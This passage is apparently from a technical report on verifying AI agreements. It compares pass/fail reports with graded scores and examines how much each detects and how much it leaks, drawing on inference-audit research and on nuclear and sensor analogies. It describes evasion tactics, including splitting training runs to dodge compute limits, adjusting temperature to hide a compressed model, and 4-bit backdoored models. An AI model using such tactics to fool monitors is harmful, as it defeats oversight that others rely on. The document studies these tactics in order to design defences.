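Reports on exact conditions can hide a violation in the same way, even though they have no noise or physical ambiguity. Suppose an agreement requires every model to use fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, a level that a US executive order once set as a reporting threshold. A developer trains a model in four stages of 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that each stage used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. All four proofs are sound, but the model used 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total, which exceeds the limit.

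Each report fully conveys whether its condition was met, but that condition applies to a single stage, while the rule applies to the whole model. Four passes establish only that the total is below 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The verifier doesn't know the size of each stage or that the stages belong to the same model. Developers often train models in several stages for ordinary reasons, so a violation could go undetected without any intent to deceive.

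Baker and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which small violations in different parts of a verification regime add up to a large one. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting each part's threshold at half the overall limit. For four training stages, the threshold would have to be 0.25 × 10<sup>26</sup>. This would flag a compliant developer who trained a model in a single stage of 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and it would be too high if someone added a fifth stage.

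A cumulative commitment solves the problem without a margin. It carries a hidden running total from one stage to the next:

1. At the end of a stage, the prover commits to the model's weights and to the total number of operations so far.
2. The proof for the next stage shows that training started from the committed weights. It adds the new operations to the committed total, and the prover commits to the result.
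3. The verifier receives a pass if the new total is below 10<sup>26</sup> and a fail otherwise.

| Stage | Operations in the stage | Separate report | Running total | Cumulative report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | pass | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | pass |
| 2 | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | pass | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | fail |
| 3 | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | pass | 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | fail |
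| 4 | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | pass | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | fail |

The verifier still receives one bit per stage and never sees the running total, but the violation now shows up at the second stage. The first proof must show that training began from scratch, or the total would omit any earlier work. The parties also need a way to confirm the operation counts, because a commitment fixes a number without showing that it is correct. Signed certificates from the chips could supply some of this history.

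The parties have to plan for the rule before training starts. If they later lowered the limit to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the prover could still use the committed totals to prove whether a model complied. But if they decided to limit the amount of biological data in training, or the computing a company used across all its models, one model's running total would not be enough to check compliance, and the old pass/fail reports would be even less useful.

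A verifier can check more things later if the prover commits to the underlying records. With network taps like those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an auditor could choose what to examine after the fact, provided the prover stored the hashed data for as long as the agreement required. But traffic at the edge of a data centre doesn't show how many operations took place inside, so checking a limit on total training would need additional records. If the prover never committed to those records or has since deleted them, the verifier can apply a new rule only to later training.

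## Measured losses in inference checks and other fields

The losses in the running example are calculated from assumed bell curves. The closest measurements on real AI systems concern *inference*, the use of a trained model to answer questions. A company might declare one model but serve a cheaper, compressed version, or serve a faulty one by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks, although it put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions.

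A verifier can test the declaration by re-running a sample of the answers. This requires the model's weights, so for a secret model the re-run would have to happen inside an enclosure. But rounding makes even honest re-runs differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs.

### Margins, matches and fingerprints

A language model computes a number for every token that could come next. The software adds random noise to each number and outputs the token with the highest total. The noise depends on a *seed*, the starting value of a random-number generator. If both parties use the same seed, they add the same noise and should get the same token, unless rounding changes which total is highest.

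Karvonen and colleagues give each token a score called the margin:

$$\text{margin} = z_{\text{verifier's token}} - z_{\text{prover's token}}$$

Here *z* is a token's total in the verifier's re-run. Suppose the totals are 10.00 for "cat", 9.99 for "dog" and 7.00 for "piano". If the prover's answer contains "cat", the margin is 0. If it contains "dog", the margin is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "piano", the margin is 3, which suggests a different model or different settings.

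A simpler score, exact match, amounts to a pass/fail report on every token. It records only whether the two tokens are the same, so "dog" and "piano" get the same score when neither matches. Karvonen and colleagues call it "an inherently worse classifier" because it ignores the size of the margin.

They also tested an *activation fingerprint*. Activations are the intermediate numbers inside a model, and at the point where they measured, a modern model has 4,096 or more per token. The prover and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which condenses them to a short list of numbers while roughly preserving distances. The score is the distance between the two lists.

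The experiment covered three models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, in nine configurations each. Five configurations ran the model as declared, on different chips or software. The other four broke the declaration by compressing the weights to 4 bits, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, using the wrong seed, or raising the *temperature*, a setting that scales the noise. Karvonen and colleagues report collecting about a million tokens per configuration, though their appendix tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

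They grouped the tokens into batches and measured how well each score separated honest batches from dishonest ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also calculated a version that covers only false-alarm rates below 1%. The table shows how well the scores detected 4-bit compression in the 30-billion-parameter model, the hardest of the three models to check.

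| Score | Tokens in a batch | AUC | AUC at false-alarm rates below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| Margin | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| Margin | 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Fingerprint | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 |
| Fingerprint | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Fingerprint | 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The headline result is an AUC above 0.999, using margins from 300 tokens or fingerprints from two. This ordinary AUC includes false-alarm rates that no treaty would accept. On a stricter measure, limited to false-alarm rates from 0 to 1%, margins from 300 tokens give 0.977. If Karvonen and colleagues scaled this measure in the usual way, the detection rate averaged about 95% over that range.

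The fingerprint needs about 150 times fewer tokens because a token carries only coarse information about the computation that produced it. The compressed model chose the same token as the verifier 93% of the time, and a matching token has a margin of zero. The activations differ slightly even when the tokens match, so every token provides some evidence. The gap is even wider for compressed working memory, where, at false-alarm rates below 1%, the fingerprint came close to perfect separation with 16 tokens, while the margin needed 10,000.

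But the fingerprint doesn't check how the software chose the token. A prover could write any text, run the declared model over it and produce valid fingerprints. When the prover used the wrong seed, the fingerprint's strict AUC never rose above 0.51, while the margin reached 1.0000 with 300 tokens.

### The cost of recording only a match

The appendices to *DiFR* plot exact match beside the margin but give no token counts for exact match. They list how often tokens matched, so the counts can be estimated. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the match rates imply that about 0.65% of tokens differed when the prover was honest and about 7.5% when it used 4-bit weights. If mismatches are independent, a verifier who flags any batch of 150 tokens with five or more mismatches would keep both the false-positive and false-negative rates below 1%.

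Exact match works well here for a one-bit score because honest re-runs almost always agree, so a mismatch is about 12 times more likely under violation than under compliance. Karvonen and colleagues say that margins detect deviations this large with 100 to 500 tokens.

Exact match works less well when the verifier and the prover use different chips. In the 30-billion-parameter model, about 2.6% of honest tokens differed when the prover used Nvidia's A100 and the verifier its H200, compared with about 7.2% of tokens from the 4-bit version. Exact match would then need about 450 tokens to reach the same error rates.

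A simple average of the margins would do worse here than counting mismatches, although margins could in principle separate innocent mismatches from suspicious ones. One in a thousand honest tokens had a margin above 4.02, while the same fraction of the 4-bit model's tokens had a margin above 3.07. These rare but large margins among honest tokens make the average noisy. Based on the means and standard deviations in the tables, a verifier who averaged the raw margins would need between 900 and 3,500 tokens. This estimate omits a small number of tokens that have no finite margin and that the verifier's settings would have excluded.

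Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by clipping the margins at a chosen limit, like the capped scores in the five-layer example. A well-chosen limit could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. The tables list margins before clipping, so they don't show how much better the clipped score performs than exact match, but they do show that a graded score can perform worse than a single bit if the verifier combines the scores badly.

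The best limit also depends on the violation. A limit that only one honest token in 1,000 exceeds generally worked well for detecting compression, but a much higher limit was better for rare bugs. In one simulated bug, the software ignored the model for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the two leading candidates. The average clipped margin did not reveal this bug in the 30-billion-parameter model. Setting all but the most extreme margins to zero in the same data separated buggy batches from honest ones perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Both tests require the margins, so a verifier that receives only matches and mismatches cannot run them.

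### One threshold for every model

TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprint, shows how a badly placed threshold can discard useful information in a score. It records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in a model's last layer. The verifier recomputes them and compares the differences with a single threshold meant to work for all models. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues claim in *TOPLOC* that the method detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with 100% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues object that the single threshold misses minor changes, such as storing the model's numbers with fewer bits.

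The two claims may concern different changes in precision. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each model on TOPLOC's graded differences. With these detectors, TOPLOC identified 4-bit compression almost perfectly from a few tokens. If the global threshold misses this kind of compression, it discards evidence that the fingerprint contains. A prover could agree to a different threshold for each model, which would fix this without revealing any scores.

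The right threshold also depends on what the prover declared. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* examines models that an attacker has altered to behave well at full precision and maliciously once compressed. When the tests compared compressed models with a full-precision reference, the margin score flagged honest models too, because compression alone raised the score. Comparing each model with an honest baseline at the same precision removed the false alarms and still flagged every altered model in the tests.

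A graded score can also help explain a failure. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services that offered the same Llama model, and compared each service's average margin with those of known configurations. One service scored close to the uncompressed model and another close to an 8-bit version, as each advertised. Three scored higher, but two used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably accounted for much of the difference. Pass/fail reports would have shown that some services failed, but not that one of them looked like an 8-bit model. According to the 2026 conference version of *DiFR*, such an audit needs no cooperation from the provider at temperature zero, because the software then adds no noise and the verifier doesn't need a seed.

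Even a finely graded score fails if the prover can cheat and still score as compliant. One tested score measures how probable each token was under the declared model and requires no shared seed. A prover who compressed the model could bring the average score back to normal by slightly lowering the temperature, and detection fell almost to chance. The margin still worked because the seed left the prover very few acceptable tokens to choose from.

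### When honest re-runs agree

Honest re-runs sometimes disagree, but research suggests that verifiers can use the margin to avoid many of these disagreements. *MarginGate* (2026) studied models that always choose the highest-scoring token and found that changing the batch size rarely changed their choice. When it did, the two leading tokens were nearly tied. Repeating the calculation under fixed conditions only at low-margin steps made the output fully repeatable. This meant repeating 18.6% of the steps for a Llama model and 15.1% for a Qwen model.

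*EigenAI* (2026) reports an even stronger result for a tightly controlled system, in which two machines with Nvidia H100 chips processed the same prompts and produced matching hashes in all 10,000 runs. When an A100 replaced an H100, the model's raw numbers differed by about one ten-millionth. That is enough to change a hash, so the system needs a separate group of verifiers for each type of chip. Cankaya's simulation of GPU rounding on ordinary processors might eventually remove that requirement.

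With such a system, outputs would either match exactly or not, so a one-bit report would lose no information. Karvonen and colleagues still expect statistical checks to be necessary, because real services use many kinds of chip and software. The parties to an AI agreement could either standardise the equipment or accept a noisy score. Standardising would make pass/fail reports much easier to rely on, but only for checks that repeat a computation. It would not reduce the noise in power sensor readings or interviews.

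### Radios that share a channel

Engineers have compared votes with graded reports most often in *cooperative spectrum sensing*, which Abdelkader and colleagues identify as the main subject of existing surveys of decision fusion. When a broadcaster owns the rights to a radio channel but isn't using it, other radios can, but they must first check that the broadcaster is silent. A radio behind a building might miss the signal, so several radios listen and combine their results. Each can report the energy it measured (soft fusion) or only whether the energy exceeded a threshold (hard fusion).

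A standard model of this problem gives a different result from the running example. Suppose that noise alone has an average energy of 1, and that noise plus the broadcaster's signal has an average of 10. Both vary randomly, and the signal fades and strengthens as it reflects off buildings. In the simplest case, the energy follows an exponential distribution, so one radio with threshold *t* has

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = e^{-t}, \qquad \text{detection rate} = e^{-t/10}$$

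At a 1% false-alarm rate, a single radio misses 37% of broadcasts. The table shows the results for five independent radios with the combined false-alarm rate held at 1%.

| Alarm if | Broadcasts missed |
|---|---|
| any one radio reports a signal | 2.1% |
| two of five do | 2.7% |
| three of five do | 5.9% |
| four of five do | 15% |
| all five do | 37% |
| the total energy exceeds 11.6 | 0.7% |

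The best voting rule misses three times as many broadcasts as a test on the total energy, whereas in the running example it missed five times as many as the total. Seven voting radios would do slightly better than five that reported their energy. The any-one rule, which was the worst vote in the running example, is the best here because noise very rarely produces a high reading, while a fading signal often produces one at some radio even when others barely receive it. Verifiers therefore can't copy a voting rule from another field without knowing how their own scores vary.

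The radios could also listen for longer. *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Nurellari, Aldalahmeh and colleagues, 2015) simulated sensors that detect an intruder from the energy they receive and round their scores before sending them. It concluded that taking more samples before each report can offset the rounding, but adds a delay. But its calculation keeps the rounding steps the same size as the score grows. With 100 times as many samples, the score's standard deviation is ten times larger, so each report needs about 3.3 more bits to keep the steps that size. A sensor limited to one bit can't add more, although more samples still make its vote more accurate.

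Spectrum sensing is also easier than verification in one respect. A broadcaster wants people to receive its signal, while a prover who breaks an agreement might do everything possible to keep each layer's score low.

### Testing goods in a factory

Factories inspecting a batch of goods have long had to choose between *attributes sampling*, which counts the items that fail a pass/fail test, and *variables sampling*, which uses the measured values. The difference in cost between the two methods can be much larger than it is for radios.

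Suppose a buyer tests metal rods that must meet a minimum strength. The strengths in each batch follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The buyer wants to accept at least 95% of batches in which 1% of the rods are too weak, and at most 10% of batches in which 5% are.

- **Counting rods below the legal minimum** requires 132 rods. The buyer rejects the batch if four or more are too weak.
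- **Measuring each rod's strength** requires 19 rods. The buyer rejects the batch if their average is less than about 1.94 standard deviations above the minimum.
- **Counting rods below a stricter limit** requires 29 rods. The buyer sets the test limit about 1.95 standard deviations above the legal minimum and rejects the batch if 15 or more fall below it.

Counting the rods that fail the legal minimum requires testing seven times as many rods as measuring each one. Most of this loss comes from where the threshold is set. Even in a bad batch, 95% of the rods meet the legal minimum, so most pass/fail results add little information. With a limit near the middle of the distribution, which splits the rods more evenly, the buyer needs only about 1.5 times as many rods as with full measurements.

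The designers of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by using the legal limit as the test threshold at every layer. For example, an agreement might limit how much unexplained power a cluster may draw. A sensor that failed only readings above the limit might provide little information about a prover whose readings were usually just below it. The parties could set the test threshold lower and require several failures before an accusation, with each sensor still reporting only pass or fail.

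Measuring needs fewer rods because it assumes that their strengths follow a bell curve, and it can fail when they don't. Suppose 5% of the rods come from a faulty mould and are just below the legal minimum, while the rest average 3 standard deviations above it. The average strength is then higher than in an ordinary good batch, so the buyer who averages 19 measurements would accept more than 99% of such batches, while the buyer who counts failures among 132 rods would still reject about 90%. If the buyer had to estimate the standard deviation from the sample, measuring would require about 54 rods instead of 19.

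### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice, but with an opponent who may try to deceive them. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as a rough measure of what a first bomb requires. A state could divert that much from a store of 80 containers, each declared to hold 1 kg, by emptying eight containers or by taking 100 grams from every one.

If the inspector's instrument has a random error of 50 grams, taking 100 grams from each container shifts every measurement by two standard deviations. With five containers, this is the same as the running example, so an inspector who sees only pass or fail misses about five times as many thefts as one who sees the weights.

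If a thief instead empties eight containers, a pass/fail report loses nothing, because an empty container is unmistakable. But an inspector who picks five containers at random has a 58% chance of choosing only full ones, whichever kind of report is used. The inspector would need to check 24 containers to reduce that chance to 5%. A sample that large would also reveal practically every theft of 100 grams per container, even with pass/fail reports, so it makes up for the information they discard.

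A prover could use the same two strategies against a verifier who re-runs random pieces of declared AI work, either falsifying a few records completely or altering all of them slightly. A sample large enough to catch the few false records may also provide enough pass/fail results to detect the slight alterations. As with any repeated readings, this works only if the errors are independent and the layer can take more samples.

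### No test of a complete stack

No published experiment appears to have combined the scores of several AI verification layers and compared the result with a vote. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using margins and fingerprints together for critical applications, because fingerprints detect compression quickly and margins detect faulty sampling. But they report each score's results separately. Both scores come from re-running the same model, so they belong to one layer and could fail together if the prover supplied false records.

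An experiment on a stack would have to run permitted and prohibited work on the same machines while a power sensor, a network tap and a re-run each produced a score. Researchers could then measure how far each score shifted between the two kinds of work and how often the layers made the same mistake. Someone would also have to try to hide the prohibited work from all the layers at once, because a disguise that hides it from one layer may make it easier for another to detect. Without such data, nobody knows whether voting would multiply a real stack's misses by five, as in the running example, or by much more or less.

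## How much secrecy a pass/fail report provides

Provers want pass/fail reports because they reveal less than scores do. Information theorists measure how much less in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, and a report that the verifier could mostly have predicted reveals less than that. If a compliant prover fails with probability *p*, the average amount a report reveals can't exceed its *entropy*:

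$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A report that fails 1% of the time therefore reveals at most 0.08 bits. In the running example, the best vote needs layers that each fail 10.6% of compliant provers. Each of those reports can reveal up to 0.49 bits, so the five in a round can reveal up to 2.4 bits. The limit would be 1.35 bits if the verifier received only the number of failures, and 0.08 bits if it received only the final verdict.

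The true leakage is usually lower, because part of each score is instrument noise, which has nothing to do with the prover's secrets. Suppose half the variance in a compliant prover's scores comes from the secret workload and half from noise. A pass/fail report then reveals about 0.15 bits about the workload. The full score reveals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{variance from the secret}}{\text{variance from noise}}\right) = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

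no matter how many digits it has. With a much better instrument, whose noise had a standard deviation only 1% as large as the workload's, the full score would reveal 6.6 bits, while the report still couldn't exceed 0.49. The single bit therefore protects more when the instrument is precise.

### Averages and lucky guesses

These figures are averages, which *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) identifies as the main problem with measuring leakage this way. Suppose a company's model could have any of 100 architectures, all equally likely as far as the verifier knows, and only one of them makes a layer fail. The report reveals 0.08 bits on average, but if the company uses that one architecture, the failure reveals exactly which one it is.

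*Min-entropy leakage* instead measures how much the report improves the verifier's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Here the report doubles that chance, from 1% to 2%, which counts as one bit. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that keeping a closely related measure low is a stricter requirement than keeping the average leakage low.

The verifier may have other aims, such as guessing within three tries. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes *gain functions*, which assign a value to each guess according to what the adversary wants. Whatever the gain function, a report with two possible outcomes can at most double the adversary's expected gain. This theorem assumes that the adversary's initial beliefs were accurate, and it applies to a single report.

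### How single bits add up

Five layers reporting once a month could reveal up to 29 bits in a year. Kimpson's power monitor flagged 0.6% of five-second windows while the chip was generating text. A monitor like it could reveal up to about 900 bits a day if the result for every window left the sealed box.

The verifier learns fastest if it can move the threshold. Suppose it wants to know how many operations a training run used, and knows only that the total is below 10<sup>26</sup>. It asks whether the total is below 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, then halves the remaining range with each further question. Ten pass/fail answers, each a single bit, narrow the range by a factor of 1,024, to a width of about 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

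An AI auditor that answers free-form questions is open to the same attack. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, gives the example of asking whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. His protocol therefore limits the number of questions. Each question has four possible answers, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key. But four such sessions could reveal 320 bits, so the prover would have to count questions across sessions. The time an answer takes could also reveal information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long, perhaps 20 minutes, but has not implemented this.

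With a fixed threshold, the verifier cannot narrow down the secret quantity by trying different thresholds. If the quantity never changes and there is no noise, repeating the check gives the same answer, so the verifier never learns more than one bit.

Noise that changes with every reading undermines this protection. It makes each report less reliable, but the share of failures now depends on how far the secret is from the threshold, and the verifier can measure that share. Over a long series, pass/fail reports therefore hide very little about anything that stays constant. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that half the variance comes from the workload, and that the workload's contribution stays constant while the noise changes. After a day of five-second windows, a verifier with full scores could estimate that contribution with an error of about 0.8% of its standard deviation. With pass/fail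 reports, the error would typically be about 1.8% at a fixed threshold of 1.25 and about 1.0% with a movable threshold.

If the prover draws the noise once and reuses it, the verifier can find the noisy value as precisely as it likes but can't average the noise away. The drawback is that the layer's errors no longer average out either.

Hardware can also restrict what an inspector can measure. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an analog information barrier that counts neutrons arriving within a set time window. In tests, the device distinguished a depleted-uranium fake from highly enriched uranium. Measuring a different window requires changing the circuit's components, whereas digital barriers allow this without rebuilding anything. The analog device is therefore less convenient, but it also makes it harder for an inspector to take several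 measurements when only one was approved.

### Hidden messages and deliberate faults

So far we have assumed that only the report itself gives away information. In 1978 the United States considered a plan that depended on this assumption. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the plan, which was to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. To show that there were no more than 100 missiles, a Soviet sensor in each silo would send Moscow one signed bit indicating whether a missile was present, without identifying the silo.

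In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) recounts the discovery that a digital signature could contain a hidden message. Some signature schemes use a random number for each signature, so one message has many valid signatures. A sensor could try about 1,000 random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature matched its silo's number. Anderson's remedy is a scheme that uses no random number. The United States never used the plan.

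A device can also reveal information by failing. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) showed that a chip can leak its secret key even if it checks every result and withholds the wrong ones. Suppose the chip performs an extra step only when a certain bit of the key is 1. Disturbing the chip when that step would run ruins the result if the bit is 1 and has no effect if it is 0, so an attacker can learn the bit from whether the chip returns an answer.

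In Cankaya's auditing environment, the verifier's own computer could send a message the same way, by deliberately disagreeing with the others. He counts each such fault as one bit. He wants the parties to set a limit on the total, and exceeding it would trigger an investigation.

The budget has to be large enough to allow for accidental faults. Suppose the environment runs 10,000 checks a month and uncompromised equipment fails once in 10,000. With a budget of four faults, that equipment would exceed it in fewer than 0.4% of months. But a malicious computer could choose which four checks to spoil. If the verifier sees which checks failed, that choice could carry about 49 bits, because there are over 400 trillion ways to make it. If the verifier saw only the total number of faults at the end of the month, the computer could send at most 2.3 bits. How the environment reports faults therefore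 affects the possible leak much more than whether the budget is three or four.

Keren and Polian (2019), in *A comment on information leakage from robust code-based checkers detecting fault attacks*, calculated how quickly such an attacker would be caught attacking a chip that protects a 64-bit key with nine check bits. Each injected fault reveals an average of 0.256 bits, nearly all of which comes from the 1-in-256 chance that the fault goes undetected. An attacker would need 16 faults to learn roughly four bits, and the chance that all 16 would go undetected is about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>.

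After detection, the chip can switch to a new key, which makes whatever the attacker learned useless. A company can't replace a model's weights so easily. Intent is also harder to prove in a data centre, where a mismatch might come from a cosmic ray, a software error or an attack. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures the parties should accept, and warns that even a few bits could matter in an environment that handles weights and customer data.

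Some designs deliberately give less protection to hosts who cheat. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) notes that a host who presents a fake may reveal secret information, and suggests that this could deter cheating.

### What the inspector believed beforehand

Entropy also fails to account for what the verifier believed before the inspection. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure that does. They ask how much closer to the truth an inspector's beliefs get, and show that the average is the sum of two parts:

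$$\underbrace{I(\Theta; X)}_{\text{natural learning}} + \underbrace{D\big(p_{\text{true}}(X)\,\|\,p_0(X)\big)}_{\text{corrective learning}}$$

Θ is the secret property, such as the amount of an isotope, and *X* is the measurement. Natural learning is the mutual information between Θ and *X*, which the owner can calculate without knowing anything about the inspector. Corrective learning is the relative entropy between the true distribution of measurements, *p*<sub>true</sub>, and the distribution the inspector expected, *p*<sub>0</sub>. Corrective learning is zero if the inspector expected the right distribution and grows with the size of the inspector's mistake.

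The entropy of a pass/fail report limits only natural learning. Suppose an inspector expects 1% of objects to fail, but half of them do. Natural learning is at most 1 bit and corrective learning is 2.3 bits, so the inspector could learn up to 3.3 bits per report on average. The total would be higher if the inspector had thought failure even less likely, and it has no general upper limit.

This matters for AI because many of a company's secrets have only one true value. The company knows its model's architecture, so from its point of view natural learning is zero and all the learning is corrective. In the example with 100 architectures, a company that used the revealing one would still give away 6.6 bits.

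Macdonald and Kemp tested the new measure in a simulation of 10,000 warheads. Each warhead had one secret property, whose values had a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7. The inspector started from the belief that all values in a range were equally likely, then counted radiation up to 100 times. The usual measure, the reduction in the entropy of the inspector's beliefs, rose with almost every count because the inspector kept growing more certain. The new measure fell whenever a misleading count moved the inspector away from the truth. Its correlation with the error in the inspector's estimate was 0.88, compared with 0.45 for the entropy measure.

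The two measures differed most clearly when the owner disguised the counts with a secret random number. The inspector became increasingly sure of a wrong answer, on average 9.5 units from the mean. The entropy measure counted this as steady learning, while the new measure fell in almost every case.

The main weakness of this estimate is that the owner has to guess what the inspector already believes, since a rival's intelligence service won't disclose it. Assuming the most mistaken inspector possible doesn't guarantee a safe estimate, because that inspector learns the most but may still end up knowing less than one who started closer to the truth.

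### Why bits are a poor measure of harm

Listing which of the 1,000 silos held the 100 missiles would have taken 464 bits, or 58 bytes. With that list, an attacker planning a first strike would have had to destroy only 100 silos instead of 1,000. By contrast, a sensor could output gigabytes of its own electrical noise without revealing anything about the prover.

A single bit can reveal something important. A verifier who thinks there is a 50% chance that a data centre is doing military work could become certain after one report. Under the theorem on gain functions, a report can double the chance of a correct guess, in this case from 50% to 100%. Doubling the chance of guessing a 256-bit key would still leave it negligible.

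Limits designed to protect large secrets may therefore not protect small ones. Rowstron's 80 bits are far too few to copy a model's weights. But if five numbers describe a model's architecture and each has about 1,000 plausible values, 50 bits are enough to reveal all five.

The prover can instead weight secrets by importance. Macdonald and Kemp suggest calculating how much the verifier learns about each property separately, then adding the results with weights that reflect the harm from disclosure. The prover would probably have to keep the weights secret too, since they show which facts it most wants to hide.

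The choice of test can also reveal information. Vavrek and colleagues point out that a list of attributes for recognising real warheads may itself be sensitive. Similarly, a threshold that 1% of compliant provers exceed has to be calculated from compliant provers' data, so a verifier who knows the threshold knows roughly how high their scores go before receiving any reports.

### What a graded score could reveal

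Detailed measurements can reveal a good deal about an AI workload. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used data on a system's power, memory, temperature, clock speed and utilisation to classify the work as training or inference and estimate the model's size. Even some cryptographic proofs designed to hide a model's architecture disclose its approximate scale.

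A score condenses such measurements into one number, so it reveals less than they do, but it could still reveal trade secrets. The average margins that Karvonen and colleagues used to audit public services showed which one resembled an 8-bit model, which would be a leak if the company kept its compression method secret. A series of scores from a power monitor might also show when a company changed models or how its customer traffic varied during the day, especially if the verifier compared the dates with product announcements.

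How much a score would reveal in practice is uncertain. Kimpson's and Karvonen's experiments were designed to measure detection. To measure leakage, researchers would have to run many permitted workloads and train a classifier to guess each model's size, architecture and purpose, first from the scores and then from the pass/fail reports. They would also need to repeat the test over weeks of readings, because the secrecy advantage of pass/fail reports shrinks as they accumulate.

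Nuclear inspection can't supply the missing evidence. Macdonald and Kemp say that fear of leakage has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* reports that, as of May 2026, no state had tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms-control agreement with another party.

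## Recovering detection without revealing the scores

The five-layer vote misses 8.0% of violations instead of 1.6% because each layer applies its threshold before anyone combines the evidence. The parties could let each layer report a little more, blur the scores, combine them in a sealed environment, measure something safe to show, or disclose more only after an alarm. These methods differ greatly in how much detection they recover and how much they reveal.

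### More than two grades

A layer could report a grade instead of a pass or a fail. Two bits are enough for four grades, and three bits for eight. If the scores are normal and the signal is weak, the fraction of the information that survives has a simple formula. For scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it is

$$\sum_k p_k\, m_k^2$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of grade *k* and *m<sub>k</sub>* is the average score within it. One bit splits the scores at the middle into halves that average −0.80 and 0.80, so it keeps 0.80², or 64%. With the best thresholds, two bits keep 88% and three bits keep 97%. A verifier who receives two bits therefore needs only 13% more readings than one who sees full scores, and three bits reduce this to 4%, compared with 57% for single bits.

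The second bit also helps in the running example. Suppose each layer reports a grade from 0 to 3, with thresholds at about 0.09, 1.09 and 2.09, and the verifier raises the alarm if the five grades add up to 8 or more. The false-alarm rate is then 1% and the miss rate 2.7%, so the extra bit recovers more than four fifths of the detection that the vote lost. Five near misses of 1.2, which the vote would pass, now get a grade of 2 each, and their total of 10 raises the alarm.

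Grades also limit how much damage one broken layer can do. A layer stuck on the highest grade would raise the false-alarm rate to about 10%. A layer stuck on "fail" would raise it to 5.8% under the vote. A stuck score, however, could raise the ordinary sum without limit.

A four-grade report leaks more about the secret workload than a pass/fail report does. If half the variance in a compliant prover's scores comes from the workload, the four grades reveal about 0.35 bits about it, compared with 0.15 for pass/fail and 0.5 for the full score. With a very precise instrument, the full score could reveal 6.6 bits, but the four grades could never reveal more than 1.5 bits on average, because that is their entropy.

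The choice of score matters for grades as well as for single bits. Mao and colleagues found that when few bits are available, sensors do worse if they grade raw measurements instead of likelihood ratios. They also concluded that when transmission errors flip some of the bits, a single bit loses so much that sensors need several.

### Added noise

The layers could instead report full scores after adding random noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation τ, each score's standard deviation rises from 1 to √(1 + τ²), and the detection rate of the sum is

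$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\sqrt{5}}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}} - 2.326\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With no noise, this gives 98.4%. It falls to 92%, the same as the best vote, when τ is about 0.66. At τ = 1, when the added noise is as large as the layer's own, it is only 80%.

Adding noise to the scores works less well than rounding them. If half the variance comes from the workload, noisy scores with τ = 0.66 reveal about 0.31 bits per layer, twice as much as pass/fail reports that detect violations equally well. Reporting four grades reveals slightly more than the noisy scores do, but misses only a third as many violations.

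Noise has one attraction, which is that it can support a formal guarantee called *differential privacy*. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced this in 2006 for publishing statistics about people. Applied to a layer, it requires that for any two scores *s* and *s*′ and any possible report *r*,

$$P(r \mid s) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(r \mid s')$$

No report can then be much more likely under one score than under another, whatever the verifier already knows. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Normally distributed noise satisfies only a looser version of this guarantee, which allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

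The guarantee works well for a census because the noise hides one person but barely changes a total over millions. A verification layer reports on only one prover, so the noise that hides the score also obscures evidence of a violation. By definition, every report is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times more probable under one score than under another, so its likelihood ratio for violation against compliance can't exceed *e*<sup>ε</sup>.

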